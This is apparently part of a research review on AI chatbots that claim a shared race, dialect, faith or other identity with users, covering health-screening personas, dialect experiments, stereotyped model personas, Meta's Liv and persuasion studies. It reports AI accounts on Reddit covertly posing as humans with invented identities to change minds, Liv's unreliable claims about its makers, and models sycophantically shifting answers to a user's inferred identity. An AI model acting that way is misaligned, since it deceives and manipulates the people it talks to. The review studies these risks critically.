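The in-group character scored much higher on relevance and on the feeling of a bond, though the average bond score was only just above the midpoint of the scale. Comfort hardly changed. Brief remarks, such as the chatbot saying it admired cardiology, had very little effect, so it wasn't enough for the chatbot to talk about itself.

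The main difficulty is that only people in the in-group condition chose whom to talk to. They read five descriptions written around their own problem and picked the one they liked. That alone could make the conversation feel more relevant, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge. A fairer comparison would give another group a choice of five advisers who know just as much about the user's situation but claim no past of their own. If those advisers did equally well, the gain would come from choice and relevant content, as supporters of the adaptation view would expect.

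The character also does less well in the transcripts than in the ratings. Users who talked to it did not open up more overall. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average depth of their messages was 0.78, compared with 0.90 for users of the plain model and 1.11 for users of the version that made brief remarks. They were already slightly less open before the character appeared, so it may not have made them more reserved. When the character revealed something personal, users followed with a deep disclosure of their own 62% of the time, compared with 25% after its other messages, which the researchers take as a sign of growing intimacy. But the character expressed less empathy than either of the other versions. The higher ratings were therefore probably not due to a warmer manner or a more revealing conversation.

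The characters were matched to users by circumstances, and the match had little to do with race, faith or dialect. About three quarters of the participants were White, and the system based the match on what they said about work. Shared background seems to have mattered less than shared skills and interests. When the model scored how well each chosen character fitted the user, shared skills and interests correlated most strongly with wanting to talk again (0.48). Shared background had a weaker correlation with wanting to talk again (0.30) and a correlation of only 0.19 with feeling a bond. Nearly all the chosen characters scored highly, which makes such correlations hard to detect.

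The results suggest that claimed experience can produce rapport, at least in one conversation about work. In the breast cancer study, by contrast, the invented survivor did not make people more willing to use the chatbot than the control did. The career character may have done better because it responded to a problem the user had just described, while Ebony opened with an unprompted story. A false claim to have had cancer may also offend people more than a false claim to have had a dull job. It may also be that people in the career study rated how the conversation felt, and would have been more cautious if they had been deciding whether to act on it.

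### Completed screenings and long-term use

These experiments measured whether people said they would have a test, not whether they had one. Intentions do predict behaviour to some extent. Maxim and colleagues cite a study in which 70% of people with a strong intention to take a bowel cancer test took one. But those people had presumably formed their intentions for their own reasons. An intention reported just after watching a pleasant animation may be less durable, and practical barriers such as the cost of travelling to the clinic would remain.

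Researchers have measured completed tests in trials of automated messages that did not rely on a shared identity. The 17 studies in the review by Raisa and colleagues include a trial of automated phone calls with 5,905 people that tracked completed stool tests. In another trial, with 1,196 people, phone messages did best, while a tailored web programme did no better than usual care for stool tests. Tailoring the message to the person made no difference. This is discouraging for anyone who expects a better-matched persona to bring more people to the clinic, although tailoring content is not the same as matching identity.

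The National Cancer Institute now lists a trial of this kind for ALEX. It invites real patients to use the virtual clinician and is designed to test its effect on both first and repeat stool tests. The trial contacts patients through MyChart, an online patient portal, but Black patients use such portals less than others do, which is why the Washington team preferred text messages. The trial may therefore miss some of the patients the matched clinician was created for.

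If 20% of overdue women book and attend after a message from the unnamed bot, a trial of Denise would need about 1,100 women for each version of the message to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. A large health system could reach that number with its ordinary reminders. The comparison should include a friendly bot without a face, so that a benefit from warmth is not mistaken for a benefit from race.

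It should also last longer than one reminder. Everyone in these experiments dealt with the persona only once, often for just a few minutes, but the home stool test works as screening only if people repeat it every year. By the third year, a patient might find Denise familiar and be glad to hear from her, or might have grown tired of her or asked her something and got a bad answer.

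## Dialect, stereotype and who represents a community

Several of the objections to Dr. Ebony concerned her name and picture, which a clinic can easily replace. A chatbot's way of speaking is harder to get right because it affects every sentence. Most of the research on this concerns African American English. In that dialect, "She be working late" means that she often works late, so a model that uses it to describe a single evening has made a mistake.

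### The sociolect experiment

Basoah and colleagues ran the largest test, with 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang, the vocabulary of LGBTQ and drag communities. Each participant watched two videos of less than a minute, such as a card trick with colour changes that most viewers miss, and then answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. An AI agent offered suggestions in standard American English for one video, and in African American English or Queer slang for the other, to match the participant. Participants could accept a suggestion or click "I'll figure it out myself".

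Each suggestion was a lead-in with a friendly offer of help and a phrase of moderate confidence, such as "I would say it's", but no answer. GPT-4 had translated these lead-ins in advance, using examples of real speech and tweets for African American English and imitating entertainers such as RuPaul for Queer slang. The researchers kept a phrase if at least four out of five checkers recognised it as the right sociolect.

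The researchers expected people to rely more on an agent that talked like them. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, where 0.2 is usually considered small. A positive number means a difference in favour of standard English, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Outcome | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 0.12* | 0.08 |
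| Trust | 0.19* | −0.03 |
| Satisfaction | 0.20* | 0.07 |
| Less frustration | 0.21* | 0.25* |
| Social presence | −0.05 | −0.23* |
| Preferred agent | 0.44* | 0.01 |

Speakers of African American English did slightly worse with the matched agent on most measures and clearly preferred the standard English agent. Queer slang speakers felt more connected to the matched agent ("social presence") but found it more frustrating, and they trusted the two about equally. The paper's abstract suggests that both groups relied more on the standard English agent, but the result for Queer slang speakers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). These figures exclude about a fifth of the participants, who did not recognise the sociolect as such.

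### Why the two groups differed

Basoah and colleagues point out that many people learn African American English from their families as small children, whereas most speakers of Queer slang pick it up later. An outsider who imitates African American English is therefore imitating how someone's family talks. The comments fit this explanation. The researchers classed 32% of Queer slang speakers' comments as expressing positive emotions about the matched agent ("I enjoy being called diva!"), compared with about 4% of African American English speakers' comments. One speaker of African American English thought the agent sounded "like a joke and not natural". Another disliked the idea of an AI using such language, especially if the programmer wasn't Black.

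Stigma probably contributed too. A few participants called the matched agent's language improper. Sandoval and colleagues note that Black Americans have long faced discrimination at work and school for how they speak, so some may have learned to expect standard English wherever competence matters.

The phrases may also explain some of the difference. RuPaul is a performer who exaggerates as part of the act, so a slightly overdone "diva" may still be fun, whereas a phrase modelled on ordinary conversation is more likely to sound wrong if it is slightly off.

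The suggestions contained no answers, so the experiment can't show whether the sociolect affected how well people told right suggestions from wrong ones. It also didn't include a real conversation. The questions were in standard English, so the agent used a dialect that nobody had used with it, and it couldn't adjust when someone found the dialect excessive. People who write to a chatbot in African American English might feel differently about a reply in the same dialect.

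### Authentic but unwanted

Sandoval and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite. They asked 228 Black Americans to judge passages that began with a real person's words, from interviews or tweets, and continued with either that person's words or a language model's. The judges didn't know which they were reading. On average, the judges found the models' African American English about as authentic as the human speech, and mostly neither mocking nor offensive.

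"About as authentic" may overstate how well the models did. On a scale from −2 to +2, the judges rated the real interviewees' speech 0.18 for features of African American English and GPT-4o mini's text 1.18. They also thought the model sounded more like a Black American (1.01) than the Black interviewees did (0.39). A model that scores so far above real speakers is exaggerating. Llama 3, one of the three models, also struck the judges as slightly mocking when it continued tweets (0.14, compared with −0.79 for the original text).

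The two studies are still compatible, because the judges read the text as part of a person's story, while the participants in the video experiment knew that an AI was addressing them. An outsider's imitation can offend even when it is accurate, so models that imitate a dialect better would not necessarily be more welcome.

The setting also matters. Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans about seven situations. Participants preferred standard English for email and other formal uses, and were more open to African American English in casual ones such as text messages. The video quiz was closer to a formal task. A mammogram reminder is harder to classify because it is a text message about a medical appointment. The clinic's safest choice is to write it in standard English and let patients switch to African American English.

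### Spelling and voice

Dialect may work better in speech than in writing. In *Finding A Voice*, three language models rewrote a chatbot's side of 100 dialogues in light, medium and heavy African American English. Twelve students who used the dialect rated the results. They scored the standard English version highest on every quality, by the widest margins on trustworthiness and suitability for the role.

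The heavy versions did worst, and they differed from the others mainly in having more respelled words, over three per turn. Respelling looks like caricature partly because writers apply it selectively. Few people pronounce every letter of "for", but a writer who spells it "fo'" for only one speaker implies that this person speaks incorrectly.

In the spoken version, the researchers used a synthetic voice based on a recording of an African American speaker. Eight students preferred this voice reading standard English to a standard American voice reading the same words, and rated it higher on all the conversational qualities. Wording with a little dialect still did fairly well, but heavy dialect again did badly. The sample was tiny, and the students watched dialogues instead of taking part. Each accent also had only one voice, so the students may have just liked one recording better. If the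 result holds up, a clinic that phones its patients could use a familiar accent without imitating dialect grammar.

The study's prompt asked for a middle-aged African American woman, but the evaluators also commented that most of the models sounded like a young man, a problem that better spelling wouldn't solve.

### How models flatten a group

A language model that plays a member of a group has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out. Much of the text that mentions "African American women" is about them as a group, so it concentrates on what sets them apart, though real women rarely describe themselves that way. The model also favours likely continuations, so it tends to produce the same typical features each time.

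In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 1,512 personas from three models with 126 real people who answered the same six questions about themselves. The words that most distinguished the models' Black personas from their White ones included "resilience", "jazz" and "Atlanta", and for Hispanic personas they included "abuela" and "salsa". The real Black participants' distinctive words included "skills", "career" and "friendly".

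Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* describes a persona of a 50-year-old African American woman that brought up gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. A real woman might mention one or two of these, but rarely all of them.

The stereotypes are mostly flattering, so a filter for insults would miss them. They were also flattering in *Marked Personas* (2023), where the models used only the positive-sounding words from a list of stereotypes about Black people.

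The researchers also measured how much the personas differed from one another. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and averaged the distance between every pair of answers from the same group. Higher scores mean more variety. The table shows results for models given only the persona's race.

| Group | Real people | AI personas | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.92 | 1.68 | 12% |
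| Black | 1.88 | 1.39 | 26% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1.97 | 1.19 | 40% |
| Asian | 1.86 | 1.11 | 40% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.91 | 1.10 | 42% |

(The formula in the paper can't produce averages much above 1 for this many answers, so the published scores are probably doubled. This would not affect the shortfalls.)

The comparison is a little unfair to the models because their prompts specified a race, while the survey invited people to describe themselves without drawing attention to race. But the prompts for White personas also specified race, and those personas lost much less variety. Adding age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status to the prompt closed about a third of the overall gap in variety, but race still dominated the answers.

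### Newer measurements

These models date from 2024, and one might expect their successors to do better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, by having them answer survey questions as people with given characteristics. They then calculated how much of the variation in answers came from differences between groups:

share explained by group = variation between groups ÷ (variation between groups + variation within groups)

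Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. This example is extreme, but the models exaggerated the role of identity for nearly every combination of question and group, and the larger models did so at least as much as the smallest.

A high share can mean that the groups are too far apart, that their members are too alike, or both. Suppose a model made the gaps between political groups four times their real size. The variation between groups depends on the square of the gaps, so it would rise from 1.5 to 24 units, and the share would be 24 ÷ (24 + 98.5), or about 20%. If the model also cut the variation within groups to a tenth, the share would reach 71%. So an error as large as 67% probably involves both distortions.

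Chen and colleagues report that the models they tested exaggerated gaps between groups two- to fourfold. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a very large study in which simulated people varied less than real ones on 154 of 164 outcomes. A longer prompt does not necessarily help. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's answers were still more alike within a group than people's were, even when the prompt included information about a particular individual's behavior.

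A clinic's persona doesn't have to reflect the variety of a whole community, since no human nurse does either. But generating a separate character for each patient is a problem, because thousands of women may get nearly identical versions of Denise.

Different models can produce different stereotypes. Claire and colleagues had three small models fill in psychological questionnaires as people of different races. All three portrayed Asian men as more submissive than White men. One portrayed Black, Hispanic and Indigenous men as 21 to 33 points more aggressive than White men on a scale from 29 to 145, while another showed no reliable difference. Questionnaire answers may not predict how a persona behaves in conversation, but a clinic that switches suppliers could still unintentionally change Denise's character.

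Claire and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who used AI companions. Participants chose a companion's race, then tried two versions of it without knowing how they differed. One version had instructions to bring up its race, and the other to claim no race. Most participants had given the companion their own background, but the vast majority preferred the version that claimed no race. Some even thought this version portrayed the chosen race better. They had apparently supplied the identity themselves, which fits the praise ALEX received for leaving race out of the conversation.

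### The case of Liv

Liv, Meta's self-described Black queer mother, had the opposite design. According to Claire and colleagues, Liv wrote about celebrating Juneteenth and Kwanzaa, and about her mother's collard greens and fried chicken. The profile attracted little controversy until the end of 2024, when an executive said the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms much as ordinary accounts do, and people then went looking for the ones that already existed.

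On January 3, 2025, the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah posted screenshots of a conversation with Liv, a Meta AI character. Ma (2025), in *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them*, a Fortune report that calls the character "Liz", describes the exchange. When Attiah asked about its creators, the chatbot listed "10 white men, 1 white woman, and 1 Asian male". It also said that its existence "currently perpetuates harm". The same account had presented itself as Italian American to a white friend of Attiah's and, when asked about this, replied that its creators had treated white as the default identity.

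Meta removed Liv the same day, along with 27 other AI profiles. According to Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025), users had complained of "digital blackface as a service", comparing Liv to the white entertainers who once painted their faces to play Black characters. Meta, however, said it removed the profiles because a bug stopped people from blocking them.

Liv's replies are poor evidence about who built it, though many readers took them as a confession. A language model doesn't normally have access to a staff list, and it can produce a plausible admission in response to a pointed question. Another of Meta's characters, Grandpa Brian, supposedly a Black entrepreneur born in Harlem in 1938, first told a CNN reporter that it was based on a real man and 99 others. It later called its biography "entirely fictionalized". It also said its developers included an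 African American consultant. Meta didn't respond when CNN asked whether Brian's story was credible.

Why Liv became Italian American is also unclear. The system may have guessed the friend's background and matched it, or it may have made up a new story for no particular reason. Two conversations are not enough to tell which, though an audit could be (a later section describes how). Either way, a user could not trust Liv's account of who she was or who had made her. A company can publish the names of the people responsible for its chatbot, which is much more reliable than having the chatbot identify them.

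### One patient, several identities

Another invented patient at the clinic, Teresa, is a woman, a Catholic, a nurse and an immigrant. A persona could share one or more of these characteristics, so somebody has to choose among fifteen possible matches.

The best persona depends on what she is asking. If she asks about a drug's side effects, she may want to talk as one nurse to another, without having the basics explained. If she asks about insurance, someone who had dealt with the system as a newcomer would seem more relevant. If she asks about contraception, a Catholic persona might reassure her or make her feel judged. A system that picks one identity from her record and keeps it will often pick the wrong one. The choice also shows her which part of her identity the clinic thinks matters, and a nurse who gets a chatty immigrant persona may reasonably feel insulted.

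Matching all four characteristics doesn't solve this. *VERA-MH* (2026), which uses simulated patients to test chatbots, warns that stereotyping is most evident when several identities are combined. *The Personality Trap* (2026) adds that models can perform poorly on combinations of traits that are rare in surveys. In the Penn State study, race overshadowed occupation even when the prompt included both. Teresa's persona might therefore talk mainly about being an immigrant and only occasionally mention hospital work.

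Even if a model combined these identities faithfully, the clinic would learn little about her opinions, because Catholic immigrant nurses disagree with one another about most things. Chen and colleagues compared their models with a simple table of how people with the same characteristics usually answer. The models at best matched the table's accuracy on American attitudes, and they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table on cross-cultural values.

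There is little direct evidence on how users with overlapping identities respond to matched personas. The sociolect experiment could have provided some, since many people speak both African American English and Queer slang, but each person could take part in only one version. Some users may not want a match. One companion user interviewed by Claire and colleagues thought a companion of another race might help by offering an outside perspective.

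The clinic can avoid most of these problems by asking Teresa what she needs. Before explaining a drug, the chatbot can ask "Do you work in health care?" and adapt the explanation to her answer, without being given a profession itself.

### What a community panel can do

The usual response to these problems is to have members of a community help design any persona meant for them. Shomir Wilson, who co-led the Penn State study, calls for a "community-centered validation protocol". A panel of community members would probably have caught Liv's fried chicken and the middle-aged woman who sounded like a young man. It could also reject the whole idea, which a developer working alone is less likely to do.

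But a small panel easily misses objections that only a minority holds. The sociolect experiment kept phrases that four out of five checkers recognised. Suppose that a phrase sounds false to 20% of speakers, and that the checkers are a random sample. The chance that at least four of the five approve is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 0.74

so the phrase would pass about three times out of four, and one user in five would dislike it. A panel of nine would contain no one who disliked it about 13% of the time. Real panels are less representative than this, because they consist of people who agreed to help build a chatbot. Dr. Ebony's designers worked with Black women and still offended others.

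A larger survey would give a better estimate of how many people object, and language models might help. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that for large, varied groups, a model can sometimes estimate the group's judgments better than a few human annotators. People remain preferable for close-knit groups about which the model has little data or mostly stereotypes. But even a perfect forecast that 80% of Black patients would like Denise wouldn't mean they had agreed to her, and it wouldn't help the 20% who don't like her.

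Panel members aren't elected either. An organisation such as Cierra Sisters, which helped to design Ebony, has members who can complain to it, so its approval carries more weight than that of nine volunteers. But the organisation still can't speak for women who have never heard of it. A sensible arrangement would let the organisation correct or withdraw the persona for everyone, and let each patient turn it off for herself.

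## How far shared identity adds to an AI's power to persuade

A clinic may consult a community before it introduces Denise, but a political campaign, a scammer or a foreign government could build a similar character without asking anyone. The danger depends on how much a shared identity adds to the AI's power to persuade, because language models are already persuasive without one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) concluded that AI was more persuasive than several kinds of human persuader, including elite competitive debaters.

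Discussions of matched personas often fail to separate three ways to influence someone. Suppose a lobbyist wants Teresa, the Catholic immigrant nurse, to vote against a new hospital tax. An AI could tailor the argument by working out what the tax would cost on a nurse's pay. It could agree with her about something else, such as staff shortages, to win her trust. Or it could appear to belong to her group by saying it is a nurse too. A single sentence can do all three: "As a fellow nurse, I agree that the wards are short-staffed, but this tax would cost people like us $200 a year." If Teresa changes her mind, we can't tell which of the three persuaded her. She may simply not have known that the tax would cost her $200 a year.

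### The Reddit experiment

The best-known attempt to persuade people with AI personas mixed all of these methods. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts that pretended to be human on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users. People there post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Some of the AI accounts claimed identities that gave them special standing in the argument. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* mentions accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

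Another model inferred users' likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the system could tailor some of its replies. The researchers say they checked every comment by hand to make sure it was harmless. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, their draft paper reported that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones, measured by deltas. The draft added that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments".

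The researchers told the forum's moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users on April 26. Many users were furious. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal action. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject's importance justified doing so. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It at first declined to block publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal, but later told the news site 404 Media that the researchers would not publish. Its ethics committee also promised stricter reviews and more coordination with online communities.

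Published figures for the size of the experiment differ. Live Science reports more than 1,700 comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) mentions 34 accounts in its introduction, but the archive it analyses contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. The higher figures probably include comments and accounts that were no longer available when the moderators released the archive.

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label these comments. It labelled 42.9% as claiming an identity in the first person and 46.1% as referring to the other person's identity. About 22% did both, since 67.2% did at least one (42.9 + 46.1 − 67.2). Even those comments did not necessarily claim the same identity as the reader. The labels were also broad, and one comment apparently counted as referring to the other person's identity because it mentioned teenagers. The model labelled 64.7% of the comments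 as appealing to direct personal experience, which no AI has.

The experiment shows how readily the system used identity, but not how much identity helped. The researchers compared three versions of the system: one wrote generic replies, one used guesses about the user, and one had learned from comments that earned deltas. No two versions differed only in the speaker's identity, and the archive doesn't record which version wrote each comment. An invented identity also changes the argument, because a supposed trauma counsellor will make points that an anonymous commenter would not.

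The comparison with human comments doesn't isolate the effect of shared identity either, because the AI comments differed from them in many ways. About three quarters of the AI comments cited outside sources such as laws or research, much more than human comments usually do. The Black critic of Black Lives Matter may also have persuaded people because they didn't expect his opinion, rather than because they shared his race. A swap test would have shown volunteers the same comment with and without the claimed identity.

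### Tailoring the argument

Researchers have studied tailoring messages to the reader far more than shared identity. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, warned that AI could become a "manipulation machine" that fits political advertisements to people's personalities without human help. The early results were mixed. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 data about each reader and found that its tailored messages were no more persuasive than its generic ones. They cautioned in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that this result might be a lower bound on the effect of tailoring, because they had tested one model with one kind of prompt.

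A debate experiment the following year gave more reason for concern. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes. Each person argued a randomly assigned side against either a human or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

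GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds than an ordinary human opponent of bringing people closer to its side. Without the information, its odds were 21.9% higher, which was not a significant difference. The information raised GPT-4's odds by about 49% (1.812 ÷ 1.219, p = 0.04). The same information did not detectably help human debaters.

The transcripts suggest that GPT-4 did not win by seeming to be like its opponents. It relied on logic and factual knowledge, while the human debaters made more appeals to similarity and told more stories. About three quarters of the people who faced GPT-4 also recognised it as an AI. The result is therefore evidence that tailored arguments work, but it is little evidence about shared identity. Each kind of opponent took part in only 150 debates, so the estimate is also rather imprecise, and a small experiment that barely reaches significance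 will usually overstate the effect.

A far larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller benefit. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about political issues. The researchers compared several ways to make a model more persuasive, measuring participants' agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale.

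| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Tailoring to the user | 0.43 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Training for persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |

The researchers tried three kinds of tailoring, which used people's stated opinions and in some cases also their age, gender and party. None added more than one point. A conversation with no special strategy moved opinions by 8.34 points, so tailoring increased the effect by about 5%. Each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points, so tailoring did about as much as one or two more claims. Some of those claims were false, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

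*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion in two experiments, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and the other with 1,819 on schools. GPT-4 moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and its tailored messages were not clearly better than a single generic one. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of about two points or more, so their results are compatible with the gain of 0.43. The researchers deliberately kept group cues out of the messages, partly because earlier work suggested that information persuades less when the sender's group is conspicuous. The experiments therefore did not test what would happen if the AI claimed to share the reader's background.

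People may be easier to influence on subjects they know nothing about. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in Britain about an invented city that was planning a flood barrier. Participants read that experts wanted money set aside for the project's risks, and then an AI assistant argued that the experts were exaggerating. The assistant made the same points to everyone, but in some versions it explained them through the person's job, studies or hobbies, and in some it added praise and emojis.

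The plain version reduced confidence in the experts the most. References to the person's background weakened this effect by about seven points on a 100-point scale, and so did warmth, but an assistant with both features did about as well as the plain one. The background references may have diluted the argument, since they made answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget. They were also clumsy, because the assistant announced that it would explain things based on the person's background, so a subtler version might do better.

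People's decisions depended even less on the style. Every version of the assistant, including the untailored one, led between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the experts' budget to reject it.

### Agreeing with the user

An AI that already agrees with Teresa about the hospital tax has little to persuade her of on that subject. Agreement is more useful to a manipulator if it earns her trust, which the AI can then use to persuade her about something else.

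In an experiment by Eder and colleagues, assistants that disagreed with participants changed their opinions most, although people find agreeable systems more persuasive. Only 3% of the 1,000 participants had reached the end of the scale, so agreeing assistants' smaller effect is not mainly due to a lack of room to move further. Part of the difference may be statistical, because people who give an unusually strong answer tend to give a milder one later, which looks like persuasion if the assistant disagreed with them. In any case, participants' own impressions were a poor guide to which assistant had influenced them.

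An AI also seems less biased to people when it shares their views. In *Artificial Ideologies*, a 2026 conference paper, 483 people used an assistant that either shared their views on politics, race or gender or presented itself as neutral. They considered the assistant that shared their views more objective, which accounted for their greater willingness to let it make decisions. This is probably because people regard their own views as correct, so they don't notice a bias in the same direction.

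A second experiment in *Artificial Ideologies* came closer to the manipulator's plan. In it, 636 people used either an agreeable or a neutral assistant, which then argued against their position on a local planning measure. Liberals who heard the AI's recommendation became less likely to support the measure, while conservatives were unaffected. This does not establish that the assistant's earlier agreement made its argument more persuasive.

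### Appearing to belong to the user's group

Separating membership from agreement is the hardest part, because people expect members of their own party to agree with them. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, separated the two in a study of 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans. Each person chose a political issue and explained their position. A chatbot then spoke as a Democrat or a Republican, and agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers assigned the chatbot's party and stance independently. The table shows how people's ratings of the conversation, on five-point scales, differed from ratings of a conversation with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them.

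| Chatbot | Satisfaction | Willingness to have similar discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, agrees | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Other party, disagrees | −0.71 | −0.82 |

Satisfaction depended mostly on agreement. People liked an agreeing chatbot from the other party much better than a disagreeing one from their own. When the chatbot disagreed, satisfaction was slightly lower if it shared the user's party (−0.80) than if it did not (−0.71). Party mattered more for whether people wanted similar discussions in future.

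Kim and colleagues found no evidence that any version of the chatbot changed people's positions on the issue. In particular, people did not move towards a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them. This is the closest thing to a direct test of group membership, and it offers little evidence that a shared identity would help a manipulator. But the chatbots had instructions to keep the discussion civil, and a system designed to persuade might have had more success.

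The conversations did change what people believed about their parties. After talking to a dissenting chatbot from their own party, people placed that party 5.4 points further from themselves on the issue, on a 100-point scale. At least four weeks later, the difference was still 3.9 points, although every other effect on how people saw the parties had faded. A fake nurse might therefore fail to change Teresa's view of the hospital tax but still change her idea of what other nurses think about it. That could matter later because people often take their group's opinion into account, and in this case no real nurse would have expressed that opinion.

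Nationality had little effect on persuasion in a smaller test. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, introduced the same model to 403 Americans as either "DiscoveryAI", an American product, or "ZhengheAI", a Chinese one. People initially doubted the Chinese model's good intentions more, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Both versions then argued against the person's opinion and moved it by an average of about ten points out of 100, with no significant difference between them. However, the experiment varied the developer's country, not a character's identity.

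The broadest identity an AI can claim to share with its user is being human, and even that seems to add little to its power to persuade. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), chatbots that claimed to be human were no more persuasive than chatbots that identified themselves as AI, either immediately or five weeks later. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot raised support for a policy by about 13 points with or without a label identifying it as AI, and nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it. In Goel's *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (2025), however, people changed their beliefs more when they thought ChatGPT was a human expert, though this gain may have come from the perceived expertise rather than from seeming human.

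### When identity works against the AI

A hostile identity can weaken an AI's influence more than a friendly one strengthens it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it, some participants read a warning that its training data favoured sources from the other party. The strongest version also showed Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, with a politician from that party.

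Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, a 28% reduction in persuasion. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who had seen the strongest warning wrote and argued more, so they were not just ignoring the chatbot. A milder warning without the photograph reduced persuasion by 23%.

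The Chinese label in the other experiment had no such effect. This may be because the label only identified where the model came from, whereas the warning gave people a reason to think the model would mislead them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* fits this explanation, since an AI label made no difference but disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its influence. If suspicion makes an AI less persuasive, shared identity may help mainly by removing that suspicion, and will add little when the user already thinks the system is neutral.

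This also means users can't protect themselves just by distrusting whatever seems to come from the other side. The economic arguments in this experiment were the mainstream view among economists, and the warning made people less willing to accept them. In the mammogram example, a patient who rejects the clinic's bot because of its apparent politics might reject good advice along with bad.

### Models that match without instructions

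The lobbyist chose to make the AI sound like Teresa, but a model may also adapt its opinions to her without being asked. Researchers call this tendency to adopt the user's views sycophancy. The model is usually responding to something the user has said about the issue, but it can also respond to who the user is, by inferring what such a person would want to hear.

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in 13 models. They wrote 450 political dilemmas and had each model comment on a related news event under four conditions: with no information about the user, with a description of the user's political group, with a statement of the user's opinion, or with both. A panel of three models, at least two of which were among the 13, then scored the answers from far left to far right.

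A user's stated opinion and a description of the user's identity could each shift a model's answer. The models that shifted most in response to a stated opinion were not necessarily the ones that shifted most in response to identity, so a developer who tests only for the first effect can miss the second. When a user gave both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. The identity descriptions came from political types defined by the Pew Research Center, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", and included their politics, so the experiment shows less about what a model would infer from race or religion alone.

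The models had instructions not to mention the user's identity in their answers, so a reader would see an ordinary commentary and have no sign that another user had received a different one. Ordinary chatbots that remember their users could produce the same result if they tailored their answers to what they remember. Such an answer combines tailoring with agreement, but it doesn't need a name, a face or a claim to belong to the user's group.

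Fu and colleagues also gave some of the models a political character of their own. This changed the model's starting position more than it changed how far the model moved towards the user. A persona can therefore change the substance of an answer as well as its apparent source. If an AI that plays a conservative persuades more conservatives, the reason may be that it makes different arguments. An experiment that tests the effect of shared identity has to hold those arguments fixed, as the ALEX team did by giving every virtual clinician the same advice.

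### How large the risk is

The evidence suggests that shared identity alone adds little to an AI's influence in one conversation. In the largest study, tailoring added less than half a point out of 100, and sharing a user's party had no detectable effect on opinions. Speakers of African American English relied slightly less on an AI that matched their sociolect. None of these experiments gives a precise estimate of identity's effect, because there still seems to be no large political experiment that varies the AI's identity while keeping its arguments fixed. But an effect of several points would be surprising.

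The risk is greater when the identity supports a false claim. Suppose an AI told Teresa it was a nurse who had watched patients suffer because of a similar tax. Its story would be invented evidence, like the career character's success story, and could change her mind even if she had no special liking for nurses. The tests of labels and party membership don't measure this danger. The danger may also be larger when people believe they are talking to a human, as they did on Reddit, because they would have less reason to question the story.

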